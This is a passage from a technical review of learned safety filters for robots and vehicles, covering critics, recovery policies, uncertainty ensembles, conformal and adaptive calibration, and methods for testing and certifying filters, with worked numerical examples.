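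Cao and Bansal also tested three existing filters and their own, which compares each prediction with the next observation, on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. With each filter, the arm replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws under each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. Under normal conditions, every filter rescued a significant number of the failed throws. When the arm jerked the dustpan, the filter without a warning signal and the one that checked the critic's consistency prevented few failures. When images arrived ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) late, the best of the existing filters rescued half as many throws as Cao and Bansal's.

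### Unfamiliar objects and ambiguous images

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a margin critic that takes as input two camera views, the robot's pose and a written constraint, such as "avoid the wine bottle". A pretrained vision-language-action model combines these inputs into one list of numbers. In simulation, a robot arm had to carry a block to a goal or wipe a table while a milk box, a wine bottle and a book were nearby.

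Without a filter, the arm hit a forbidden object in 76% of carrying episodes and 84% of wiping episodes. With the filter, the rates fell to 46% and 72%. When the filter received the objects' exact positions instead of images, the rates were 46% and 48%. Misread images may therefore explain much of the filter's poor performance on wiping, but the collision rate for carrying was high even with exact positions. The filter also lowered the success rate for carrying from 100% to 40% with images and 60% with exact positions.

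They then placed two objects in each scene and named only one in the constraint. In separate runs, a simple controller drove the arm toward each object. Touching the named object violated the constraint, while touching the other was allowed and showed that the filter was not blocking everything. The unfamiliar objects were a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box.

| Task and objects | Touched the forbidden object | Touched the permitted object |
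|---|---|---|
| Carrying, familiar | 26% | 74% |
| Carrying, unfamiliar | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping, familiar | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping, unfamiliar | 56% | 70% |

On the carrying task, the filter allowed more contact with forbidden objects and less with permitted ones. On the wiping task, the arm touched both kinds of object more often, which suggests that the filter intervened less. The increase in permitted contact would have looked like an improvement if it had been the only measure.

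In a third task, the written constraint named the next block to grasp, and the filter had to steer the gripper toward it. With three blocks, new colours made almost no difference, and the arm followed the correct order in 82% of runs, compared with 80% for familiar colours. Changing both colour and shape reduced the rate to 72%. With four blocks, new colours reduced it from 64% to 44%. These results are less informative about avoiding danger, because the margin is negative wherever the gripper is not above the right block, so the filter acts more as a guide.

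Tabbara and colleagues watched recordings of failed runs to find the causes. On the carrying and wiping tasks, safety was poor mainly because the filter missed dangers. When the arm and an obstacle overlapped in the main camera's view, the image did not show whether they were touching or one was behind the other, and the wrist camera showed too little of the arm to tell. When two forbidden objects stood close together, the filter did intervene, but it could steer the arm away from one and into the other.

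In other runs, the arm failed to complete the task. It jittered in front of an obstacle because the controller kept returning to its fixed plan. In the stacking task, the filter often left the gripper in a pose from which the controller could not grasp the block. With four blocks, the arm also knocked into the stack, because the written constraint covered only the stacking order and the filter was not designed to prevent these collisions.

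The filter normally tests randomly altered versions of the proposed action and picks the closest one that passes. Tabbara and colleagues compared this search with executing the fallback policy's action directly. With images, direct execution had slightly fewer collisions than searching (44% against 46% for carrying, 66% against 72% for wiping). With exact positions, it had more collisions for carrying (60% against 46%) and fewer for wiping (38% against 48%). Searching was not consistently worse, but this is a weak test of whether it does harm, because the fallback policy itself came from a long search for high scores.

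A critic can also learn mistakes from incorrect failure labels. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on 250 images of failures and 250 of safe situations. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized 56.4% of the failures and 95.2% of the safe images. Two other models labelled every image safe, which gave them an accuracy of 50% without detecting a single failure. If only 1% of images showed failures, about 89% of Gemini's alarms would be false. For training, Tabbara and colleagues therefore used distances from the simulator instead of these models' labels.

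### Why recovery fails in the same places

A recovery policy often learns what is safe from the critic that triggers it, as in the model-free version of Recovery RL and the fallback policy of a margin critic. Training then steers the policy toward the actions the critic rates safest, so it can learn to choose unsafe actions that the critic mistakenly rates as safe.

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle. Braking has a true risk of 0.2, and the critic scores it correctly. Swerving left has a true risk of 0.8, but the training data contain no left swerves and the critic scores it at 0.05. If the task policy proposes accelerating, the critic may correctly raise an alarm, but the recovery policy will then swerve left because that action has the lowest score. If the task policy had proposed the swerve itself, the critic would have accepted it. The critic cannot detect the recovery policy's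 error because the recovery policy relied on the critic's own mistaken score.

Human demonstrations, a verified controller or a planner with its own dynamics model can provide information that does not come from the critic. This may partly explain why Recovery RL's planner did better than its learned recovery network on the block tasks.

The recovery policy can also create new blind spots for the critic. In Tabbara and colleagues' stacking task, the recovery policy sometimes moved part of the arm out of the main camera's view. The critic then had to score actions with incomplete information about the arm's position.

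However, a fallback policy that shares the filter's critic can sometimes still succeed. Cao and Bansal improved their results by making the filter intervene earlier, without retraining the fallback policy. That policy had learned in the same flawed world model as the critic, but it could still keep the tomato in the dustpan if it took over in time.

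## Making a critic cautious where data are thin

No training method can make a critic right about actions its data do not cover, but the designer can choose the direction in which it errs. The least demanding remedy uses only the yes-or-no failure signal that the critic already learns from. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add a term to the critic's loss that makes it overestimate the current policy's risk:

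α · (average score of the logged actions − average score of the current policy's actions)

Training minimizes the loss, so this term raises the scores of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the scores of actions in the replay buffer. If the policy chooses actions in the same proportions as the buffer, the two effects cancel.

Suppose that in one state the car braked in 80% of the logged steps and coasted in 20%, while the current policy would brake 60% of the time and coast 40%. Both actions have a training target of 0.2. If the critic stores a separate score for each state and action, the loss is smallest when each score equals the target plus α(p/b − 1), where p is the policy's probability for the action and b is the action's share of the logged steps in that state. With α = 0.5, the value Bharadhwaj and colleagues used, coasting scores 0.7 and braking scores 0.075.

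The critic's average score over the policy's choices is now 0.325 instead of 0.2, so it overestimates the policy's risk, as intended. But it underestimates the risk of braking, which is now less common in the policy's choices than in the log. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 would accept braking even though its true risk is 0.2. The added term therefore makes the critic cautious on average, but doesn't guarantee that it is cautious about each action the filter compares.

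### A threshold that tightens after failures

At each step, the agent samples up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one that scores at or below a threshold. If none passes, it executes the action with the lowest score. The algorithm sets the threshold to

(1 − γ)(χ − V)

where χ is the probability of failure per episode that the designer permits, and V is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and V = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. It is so small because the proof allows for the extra risk of each action to accumulate over about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. A hundred times 0.0002 is 0.02, the gap between the recent failure rate and the limit.

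If the recent failure rate rises to 0.05, the threshold becomes −0.0002. A probability cannot be negative, so an accurate critic rejects every action, and the agent executes the least risky of its 100 samples.

This fallback rule may determine the action at many steps even when the failure rate is within the limit. If 1% of episodes end in failure, an accurate critic without a discount would give the first action of an episode an average score of 0.01, which is 50 times the threshold. Discounting lowers the score, but a 1% chance of failing 250 steps later still gives a score of about 0.0008, or four times the threshold.

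### What the bound on failures requires

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability after a policy update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

- χ is the designer's limit.
- ζ is the error in the measured failure rate, which shrinks as the agent collects more samples.
- Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the extra risk of an action compared with the policy's usual choice. It lowers the bound because the true risk is below the estimate.
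- The last term covers the change in the policy, which leads the agent to different states. The algorithm limits how differently the old and new policies may choose actions, and δ is that limit. The remaining factor, ε, is the largest average extra risk of the new policy's actions in any state.

The last term is very large at the published settings. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it equals about 1,400 times ε, so an ε of 0.001 adds 1.4 to the bound on a probability, which can't exceed 1. The overestimation term would have to cancel this. In the worst case that Bharadhwaj and colleagues consider, with ε = 2, the bound guarantees a failure probability within χ only if Δ exceeds 28. But they cap the critic's scores at 1, so Δ can't be much more than 2. The theorem explains why overestimation and small policy updates help, but it places no useful limit on failures in the experiments.

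### Fewer failures in five simulated tasks

In two tasks, a point robot or a car had to reach a goal without spending too long in traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or moving it out of a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot learned to walk without falling, starting from a controller that could already keep it standing.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues ran each method with four random seeds and a limit of χ = 0.03. Their method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. Constrained policy optimization and an ensemble of critics also reached almost zero failures, but later in training. The strength of the added term, α, seems to have mattered little, since performance was nearly the same at 0.05, 0.5 and 5.

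Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning. Quite a few failures still occurred at χ = 0, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to the neural network's errors early in training. The threshold formula supports this explanation, because at χ = 0 the threshold is never above zero. The agent should therefore nearly always have executed the action that the critic scored lowest, and a stricter threshold could not have helped. The paper reports that failure rates fell to the specified limits after about 500 episodes.

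### Several critics instead of one

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and to extrapolate differently elsewhere, so a wide spread in their estimates can be a sign that those estimates are unreliable. Suppose five critics have trained on speeds up to 8 m/s. At 6 m/s, they all estimate that the car needs about 4.5 m to stop. At 12 m/s, their estimates are 13, 14, 16, 18 and 20 m. The true distance is 18 m, so a filter that uses the longest estimate starts braking in time.

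This works only if the members make different mistakes. If all five networks extrapolate in a straight line, they will all predict about 14 m, and the filter will get no warning. Networks of the same design that train on the same data often extrapolate in similar ways. A change that the input doesn't reveal, such as a wet road, also won't make the members' predictions differ. On the slippery stretch in Cao and Bansal's car test, all the members predicted the old speed.

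### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

An alarm at the moment of disagreement may come too late, because the robot may already be in a state it can't recover from. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore trains the critic to steer the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

Their filter learns inside a world model, like the image-based margin critics described earlier. They use a simulated car to show why this is risky. The training data never include a certain forbidden region, and in the world model's imagined rollouts, a car that drives into the region suddenly reappears somewhere safe. A critic trained on these rollouts learns that the region is harmless.

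Seo and colleagues add an ensemble of small networks, ten for the car and five for a robot arm, that predict the world model's next latent state. Each network outputs an average prediction and a spread. The uncertainty score, called the Jensen-Rényi divergence, measures how much the networks disagree. It is the uncertainty of the combined prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual networks.

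Suppose two members predict a single number, and their predicted means differ by 2. If both predict a standard deviation of 1, the score is 0.38. If both predict 3, the score is 0.05, because the two predictions largely overlap. Both members then predict a noisy outcome, and more data would not reduce the noise. A score based only on the gap between the means would be the same in both cases.

When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the algorithm gives the transition a negative margin, as if the robot had failed. The margin critic's usual training then propagates this value to earlier states, and the fallback policy learns to avoid known failures and unfamiliar transitions.

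### Conformal calibration

The designer still has to decide how much disagreement is too much. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from examples that the networks did not train on.

Suppose a designer records one uncertainty score for each of 99 ordinary runs and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm on the next one. The designer sets the threshold at the 95th smallest score. If the new run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. With N runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up. This method works for any distribution of scores.

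The argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new scores would not change their joint probability. Successive steps of one run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the steps before it, so Seo and colleagues calibrate on whole runs. In a block-lifting task, they recorded 100 runs and, for each run, found the uncertainty value that 95% of its steps stayed below. They used the 96th smallest of these 100 values as the threshold. For a new run of the same kind, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of its steps will trigger a false alarm.

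This guarantee does not cover missed dangers. The calibration runs contain only familiar behaviour, and an extremely high threshold would also satisfy it. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold can do better or worse. Seo and colleagues used 30 runs and a target of 90% in a task with a Jenga tower. By their formula, the share of new runs within the threshold would typically vary by about five percentage points from one set of 30 to another.

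Switching on a filter can break exchangeability. If nobody braked hard in the calibration runs, those runs contain no network scores from hard braking. A filter that often brakes hard then produces different runs, and the false-alarm rate may be far from 5%. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this problem for their own calibrated filter when the calibration runs contain no recovery actions. The designer can record new runs with the filter on, but a threshold based on those runs makes the filter intervene at different times, which changes the runs again.

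### From a simulated car to a Jenga tower

Seo and colleagues first tested whether uncertainty alone could reveal a forbidden region that none of the car's 1,000 training runs had entered. With the calibrated threshold, their critic correctly classified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states classified correctly to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states classified correctly to 85%. The calibrated threshold therefore worked well here, although the guarantee alone did not ensure that it would.

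In a second car test, the area outside the map was safe but unfamiliar. To stop the filter from treating it as dangerous, the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. A real robot would usually need another way to tell harmless unfamiliar places from dangerous ones.

In the simulated block task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions. Every filter except the conservative-loss one used the world model, and the last two treated high uncertainty as failure.

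| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did neither | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Margin critic without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Conservative loss on logged data | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| Uncertainty from the gap between average predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Jensen-Rényi uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The simpler uncertainty measure led to slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. Seo and colleagues attribute this excess caution to the fact that the measure does not separate noise from a lack of knowledge.

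The conservative loss in the third row belongs to the same family as the one Bharadhwaj and colleagues used. Another conservative method failed as often as the arm with no filter. Seo and colleagues conclude that conservatism alone cannot replace identifying the situations to avoid. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic kept training on new experience, whereas the critics in Seo and colleagues' comparison learned only from a fixed dataset.

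In a hardware test, a Franka arm had to take a block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data contained 720 runs, 90 of which ended in failure. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the one that ignored uncertainty.

If even the fallback policy's action exceeds the uncertainty threshold, the method treats the filter itself as unreliable, and the robot stops and asks for human help. Changing the colour of the target block did not trigger a stop, but much larger changes to the scene did.

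### Adjusting the threshold during use

A threshold set in advance stays the same even if the critic's errors grow after deployment. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the calibration as errors appear, so it does not require exchangeable data. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies it to a margin critic, for which higher scores mean more safety.

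One step after each action, the filter computes the critic's training target from the new observation. The error is how far the original score exceeded this target. The filter keeps a list of past errors and adds a high percentile of them to the minimum score for the next proposal. In one test, a fixed filter accepted any proposal that scored at least 0.1. If the chosen percentile of past errors is 0.3, the adaptive filter raises this minimum to about 0.4, plus a small amount that depends on the current margin.

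The percentile itself changes after every step. Let α be the target rate of errors above the allowance, and let α′ be the rate that the filter currently uses to choose the percentile. The update is

α′ ← α′ + λ(α − miss)

where miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the values Huriot and colleagues used for a simulated car, a miss lowers α′ by 0.04 and makes the filter stricter. A step without a miss raises α′ by 0.01. One miss therefore cancels four steps without a miss, and the long-run miss rate approaches 20%. If α′ starts at 0.2, the average rate after T steps is within 17/T of the target. After 1,000 steps it is at most 21.7%, but after 100 steps it could still be 37%.

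This guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call a soft safety guarantee, concerns the critic's predictions, not collisions. They also claim that at least 80% of the task policy's own steps will meet the safety requirement in the long run. This doesn't follow, because the guarantee is an average over all steps, including those the fallback policy controls. Suppose the fallback policy controls 424 of 1,000 steps, as it did on average in one experiment. If all 200 permitted misses fall among the task policy's 576 steps, its miss rate is about 35%.

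In that experiment, a simulated car had to reach a series of goals among obstacles, using only camera images. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps, and the learned critic itself determined which steps counted as unsafe.

| Filter | Steps rated unsafe | Steps under the fallback policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 0 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
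| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

Huriot and colleagues consider the trade-off between safety and task performance favourable because the agent reached about as many goals with the adaptive filter as with the fixed one. However, both filters cut the number of goals reached by at least three-quarters compared with no filter. In a simpler test with random disturbances to a car's speed and steering, the adaptive filter reduced unsafe steps from 3.4 to 2.4 per run of about 600 steps, and the car always reached its goals.

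### Comparing predictions with observations

The critic's output can match its training target while both are wrong about the real machine. Cao and Bansal therefore apply the same update rule to a different error, the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the next image.

The filter searches for the state with the lowest safety value within a radius of the next predicted state, and it sets that radius based on recent errors. For example, if the predicted state has a value of 0.5 but a state within the radius has a value of −0.1, the filter switches to the fallback policy. When predictions are accurate, the radius shrinks and the filter behaves almost like an ordinary one.

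In the slippery-road test, the prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the slippery region, and the filter intervened early enough to steer around the obstacle. The method is reactive, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge, so the filter responds too late if the first large error causes the accident.

The radius has an upper limit, because a very large ball would include latent states that don't correspond to any real situation. Cao and Bansal set this limit by conformal calibration on whole runs. Their theorem bounds the share of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the radius. For the real arm, they calibrated on 30 runs with loose settings, and the theorem gives at least a 75% chance that this share is no more than 45% plus a term that shrinks over time. This guarantee is too weak to provide much assurance, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental. Each decision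 took about 40 ms, roughly twice as long as with the other filters, but fast enough for the arm's 15 decisions per second.

### Caution based on the task policy's confidence

Borquez and Fisac adjust the filter according to how familiar the situation is to the task policy. In simulated racing tests, they trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, on the policy's laser scans. A large reconstruction error indicates an unfamiliar scan and lowers the confidence score.

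At full confidence, the filter uses the permissive setting from the earlier racing comparison, and at zero confidence it uses the cautious one. If the clearance is 1 m, the permissive setting requires at least 45 cm to remain after the next step, and the cautious setting requires 92 cm. Under the conditions the filter was designed for, every setting between these limits is safe, so a wrong confidence score can slow the car but not make it unsafe. On the normal surface, the adjustable filter averaged 30.2 seconds per lap, compared with 30.4 for the permissive setting and 31.4 for the cautious one.

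On a slippery surface, the method helps only if confidence is low where the filter's model is wrong. This was true in Borquez and Fisac's tests, where the problems occurred at unfamiliar sharp corners. On an icy but familiar straight, confidence would stay high and the filter would remain permissive. They describe the results as preliminary and have not tested the method on a real car.

### When caution keeps the agent from learning

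An overcautious filter can leave the agent stuck, and its false alarms can persist because the agent never tries the blocked actions.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues recognize that too much overestimation would stop the agent, because it would keep sampling actions without finding an acceptable one. The limit of 100 samples ensures that the agent always acts and collects new data, but it also means that the safety condition does not hold early in training, when the critic is least accurate. Even then, the new data mostly cover the actions that the critic already considers least risky.

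When Seo and colleagues' filter halts, a person must resolve the problem. Seo and colleagues suggest that future work could use the uncertainty score to guide safe exploration, so that the robot collects data where the world model is weakest. During normal operation, the filter steers the robot away from those places, which may be why it often left the arm stalled in Cao and Bansal's simulated tests.

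Cao and Bansal's filter lets the robot enter unfamiliar regions and becomes less cautious if the predictions prove accurate there. Some runs still did not complete the task, because the task policy had not learned to continue after the fallback policy moved the arm away.

Huriot and colleagues' filter becomes less cautious even without such evidence. After many misses, it sets the allowance to infinity and switches to the fallback policy. No error can exceed an infinite allowance, so every step then counts as a success and raises α′ (by 0.01 with their car settings) until the task policy can regain control. This keeps the filter from blocking the task policy forever, but the filter may return control while the critic is still wrong.

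These adaptive filters change how much the system relies on its learned components, without retraining the critic. To remove a persistent false alarm, the designer still needs to find out what happens after the rejected action. One way is to record the actions the filter blocks most often, try them in a simulator or with a person present, and add the results to the critic's training data.

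## Testing the mechanism before relying on it

Calibration can make a learned filter more cautious, but only testing shows how often the finished system fails. The system needs to be frozen before the test, because a critic or recovery policy that keeps learning afterwards may behave differently from the version that passed.

### Counting violations

The count of violations should start with the first data the designer collects, with separate totals for data collection, pretraining, tuning, training and final evaluation. Dalal and colleagues, for example, reported zero violations, but their count leaves out 1,000 episodes of random actions. Such omissions can hide many violations. In the image-based maze of Thananjeyan and colleagues, 3,466 of the 20,000 logged transitions, about 17%, contained a violation.

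Results also need a separate column for violations beside task success, because their ratio doesn't show either value. Thananjeyan and colleagues drew their reward curves only from episodes without violations. An agent that crashed in nine out of ten episodes and did well in the tenth could look good on such a curve, so readers also need the violation counts, which they plot separately. Oh and colleagues also plot cumulative violations separately from return. Their plot shows that their filter allowed some violations when it relied on a learned value instead of simulating its fallback policy.

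The definition of a violation can change the result. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports collisions, task success and "safe success", the share of episodes in which the robot finishes the task without a collision. Its benchmark records a collision when an obstacle's displacements along the three axes add up to more than 1 mm, so a light brush counts as much as a hard knock. The researchers therefore replayed the recorded actions and recounted collisions using a 10 mm threshold. If a filter's advantage disappeared at that threshold, the filter would have prevented only light touches.

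The tester must also choose a denominator for the violation rate. Suppose one robot meets 10 hazards and mishandles 1, while another meets 100 and mishandles 5. The second mishandles more hazards in total but fails half as often per hazard. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, divides violations by the number of hazardous situations that arise. It also measures coverage, the share of the hazards in reference demonstrations that the robot encounters. Low coverage can reveal that a robot avoided violations only because it stalled early, for example before reaching a shelf where it could have knocked something off.

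To compare filters, the tester should give them all the same task controller. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated vehicles and measures safety and task progress separately.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

The test of the critic itself uses states and actions outside its training data. The tester lets each situation play out, in a simulator or another setting where failure is tolerable, and compares the outcome with the critic's score.

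A high accuracy can still leave a critic almost useless as an alarm when danger is rare. Suppose 0.1% of steps are dangerous, and the critic is right about 95% of the dangerous steps and 95% of the safe ones. In 100,000 steps, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous steps | 95 | 5 |
| Safe steps | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are real. The filter would override about one step in twenty, nearly always unnecessarily. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging this critic, because a critic that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.9% of steps.

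Scores near the threshold need a separate check, because most steps score far below it and dominate any average. With a threshold of 0.1, the tester could collect 1,000 cases that score between 0.08 and 0.12 and continue from each with the policy that the critic evaluates. If the critic has no discount, about 100 of these runs should end in a violation, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 20. A count of 200 would mean that the filter accepts about twice the intended risk. For a discounted critic, a violation after k steps counts as γᵏ instead of 1.

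### Recognizing danger and choosing an action

A filter that picks among several actions needs a critic that can distinguish between them. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested whether critics can do this on simulated robot arms. At each decision, the task policy proposed 16 short action sequences, and an exact copy of the simulator determined which would break a constraint. Bolla trained five critics that received the proposed sequence as input and a sixth that received only the current state.

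Each critic's score was the probability that it rated a dangerous case as riskier than a safe one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Across all decisions, the five critics scored between 0.778 and 0.864. The critic that never saw the action also scored 0.864, so these scores mostly reflect how dangerous the moment was. When Bolla compared only sequences proposed at the same decision, the five critics scored between 0.551 and 0.560, barely better than guessing.

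The training data may be partly to blame. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions offered both safe and unsafe sequences, and all came from one policy. Bolla's results show that the usual pooled score can miss the problem, but with such limited data they don't show that critics in general cannot rank actions. The better test is easy to run wherever a simulator can save and restore its state.

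### Starting the rescue at the edge

A recovery policy that always starts with plenty of room will have an excellent record, so it should be tested with little room to spare. For the car at 10 m/s, that means braking from 13 m rather than 30 m. The hardest starting states are those the system reaches after an action that only just passed the filter, so the tester should collect these states, hand control to the recovery policy in each and count the violations. The test should include the real delay between the alarm and the first corrective action. At 10 m/s, the car travels a metre in a tenth of a second, but it has only half a metre to spare when braking from 13 m.

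*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separately evaluates its filter policy in this way. It measures how long the policy can keep the agent safe when it starts from a chosen mixture of states, and stops training the policy when the average time no longer improves. However, these trials run inside a learned model, so a rescue that works only because the model is wrong will also pass.

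Testing the parts separately can also show which one contributes most. Bolla built a filter that used the exact simulator to choose among the policy's 16 sequences. If all of them were unsafe, the filter tried two hand-written fallback motions, a lift and a lift away from the nearest object. Without the fallback motions, the share of safe episodes was 5.8 percentage points lower on one set of tasks and 9.5 points lower on another. Without the choice among sequences, it was only 0.8 and 3.5 points lower, and these differences could be due to chance. The fallback motions alone therefore provided most of the benefit.

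### Proposed and executed actions

The log should contain both the policy's proposed action and the filter's output at every step. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of steps on which the two differ by more than a small tolerance. It also reports the share of steps on which the filter had to relax its constraint. Without that figure, a tester would count those steps as ordinary interventions.

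The size of the corrections matters as well as their frequency. An average correction of 0.01 could mean a correction of 0.01 at every step or a correction of 1 on one step in a hundred. Constant small corrections may point to chattering, while rare large ones may point to a few situations that the task policy handles badly.

A filter can make a policy much safer even if it rarely intervenes. On one of Bolla's task sets, the exact filter overrode the policy's first choice in only 4.9% of decisions but raised the share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94.0%. Bolla ran each of 200 episodes twice, once with the filter and once without, using the same layout and random noise. The filter made 50 unsafe episodes safe, but it also made 3 safe ones unsafe, which an unpaired comparison would have hidden. Task success fell from 88% to 83% with the filter on.

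If anyone might run the policy without its filter, the tester can have the filter compute its actions without applying them. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) describes an audit of 75 trained policies, each over 100 unfiltered episodes. Across 21 of them, policies whose actions broke the filter's constraints by more also tended to collide more often, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would be perfect agreement). The filter's computed actions cannot reveal dangers that the filter misses, so safety violations must be counted using a separate sensor or the simulator.

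### Changing the conditions

The tester should then repeat these measurements under conditions the system was not trained for, and make each change larger until the system fails. Cao and Bansal did this in simulation by halving and doubling their world model's time step of 0.1 s and by delaying its images by two or four steps. Tests with new objects should include both a permitted object and a forbidden one, as Tabbara and colleagues' tests did.

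A filter can still detect unsafe actions after an error that makes it much worse at choosing safe replacements. Bolla shifted the object positions that the exact filter received. With a median error of 2.35 mm, the filter still recognized unsafe proposals well, scoring 0.95 on the measure used for the critics. But when the first proposal was unsafe and a safe alternative existed, it chose a safe one only 61% of the time, down from 100% (picking at random would give 28%). On another set of tasks, a friction error of 10% in either direction did more harm than a position error of 9.42 mm.

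Tests with artificial noise can also overstate how well a filter will work with a real sensor. Bolla compared a camera-based position estimator with random errors of about the same median size, roughly half a millimetre. The filter's safety gain was 6.5 percentage points smaller with the estimator, whose errors were occasionally much larger. At a quarter of decisions, the estimator's errors in the positions of the objects being handled made the simulator treat a constraint as already broken, so the filter raised no new alarm.

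Replaying recorded actions makes these tests repeatable, but the recorded actions stay the same when the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal point out that the stalling they saw in simulation could not arise in their hardware tests because those tests used replays.

Finally, the tester can change the task policy. With the filter frozen and switched on, they can train a policy in simulation that is rewarded only for causing violations. Saunders and colleagues' Blocker passed a test of this kind in Pong. Any violation the policy finds is an error to correct. If it finds none, the result depends on how good the search was and doesn't measure the remaining risk.

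### How many clean episodes are enough

If each episode independently ends in a violation with probability p, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%. A higher violation rate would make such a run even less likely, so 300 clean episodes support a rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at this confidence level is 3/n.

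The tester needs about 30,000 episodes without a violation to support a violation rate of one in 10,000. At two minutes per episode, that takes 1,000 hours. If one violation occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 episodes.

Published violation rates of zero often come from few test episodes. On a cart-pole balancing task, the Koopman paper reports a violation rate of 0.000 for its filter, compared with 0.230 for soft actor-critic. The evaluation used three training runs with ten episodes each. Even if no step in those 30 episodes broke the limit, the true share of episodes with a violation could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, and as high as 26% for any one of the three policies. The data show that the filter reduces violations, but not that violations are rare enough for a machine that must almost never fail.

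The calculation requires independent episodes drawn from the conditions of actual use. Running a deterministic policy 300 times from the same starting state in the same simulator provides no more evidence than running it once.

### Certifying a learned safe set

A margin critic makes a claim about a whole region, namely that its fallback policy can keep the system safe from every state that scores above some level. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) check such a claim after training. They draw N random states from the region, simulate the learned safety policy from each and count the failures, k. With confidence 1 − β, the unsafe share of the region is at most ε if

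Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples. The left side is the chance of seeing at most k failures if the unsafe share were exactly ε. When k = 0, it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, the same calculation as for clean episodes.

Lin and Bansal derive the bound from scenario optimization, which imposes a requirement on a random sample of cases instead of on every possible case. They show that conformal calibration leads to the same formula, so applying both methods to one sample gives no more assurance than applying either alone.

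The main example has three simulated cars that must avoid one another, described by nine variables. In one region, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states led to a failure, so at least 99.979% of the region's states are safe, with 90% confidence. An earlier method could certify only regions with no sampled failures. Allowing some failures enlarged the certified region from 0.56 to 0.81, where 1 appears to represent all the states considered. With β set at 10⁻¹⁶, the guaranteed safe share fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%.

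A certificate means little without the size of its region, because a region containing only easy cases, such as parked cars, would pass. For a simulated rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, Lin and Bansal could not certify any region at 99.99%. They then retrained the value network on the simulated outcomes of its own safety policy, giving overoptimistic errors 1,000 times the weight of cautious ones, and certified a region of size 0.19. For the three cars, the same step enlarged the region only from 0.782 to 0.8. Later work, such as *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025), treats the learned safe set as only a candidate until this kind of check has shrunk it.

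Samples used to choose a region cannot also certify it, because if the tester trims the region until it excludes every observed failure, those samples will necessarily show none. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) shrinks a region in this way, but counts only a fresh batch of samples from the final region as verification. It leaves a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work. Even with fresh samples, repeated attempts make it more likely that an unsafe region will pass. A region that is 1% unsafe has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 300 samples, and roughly a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent attempts.

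### Dangers that sampling can miss

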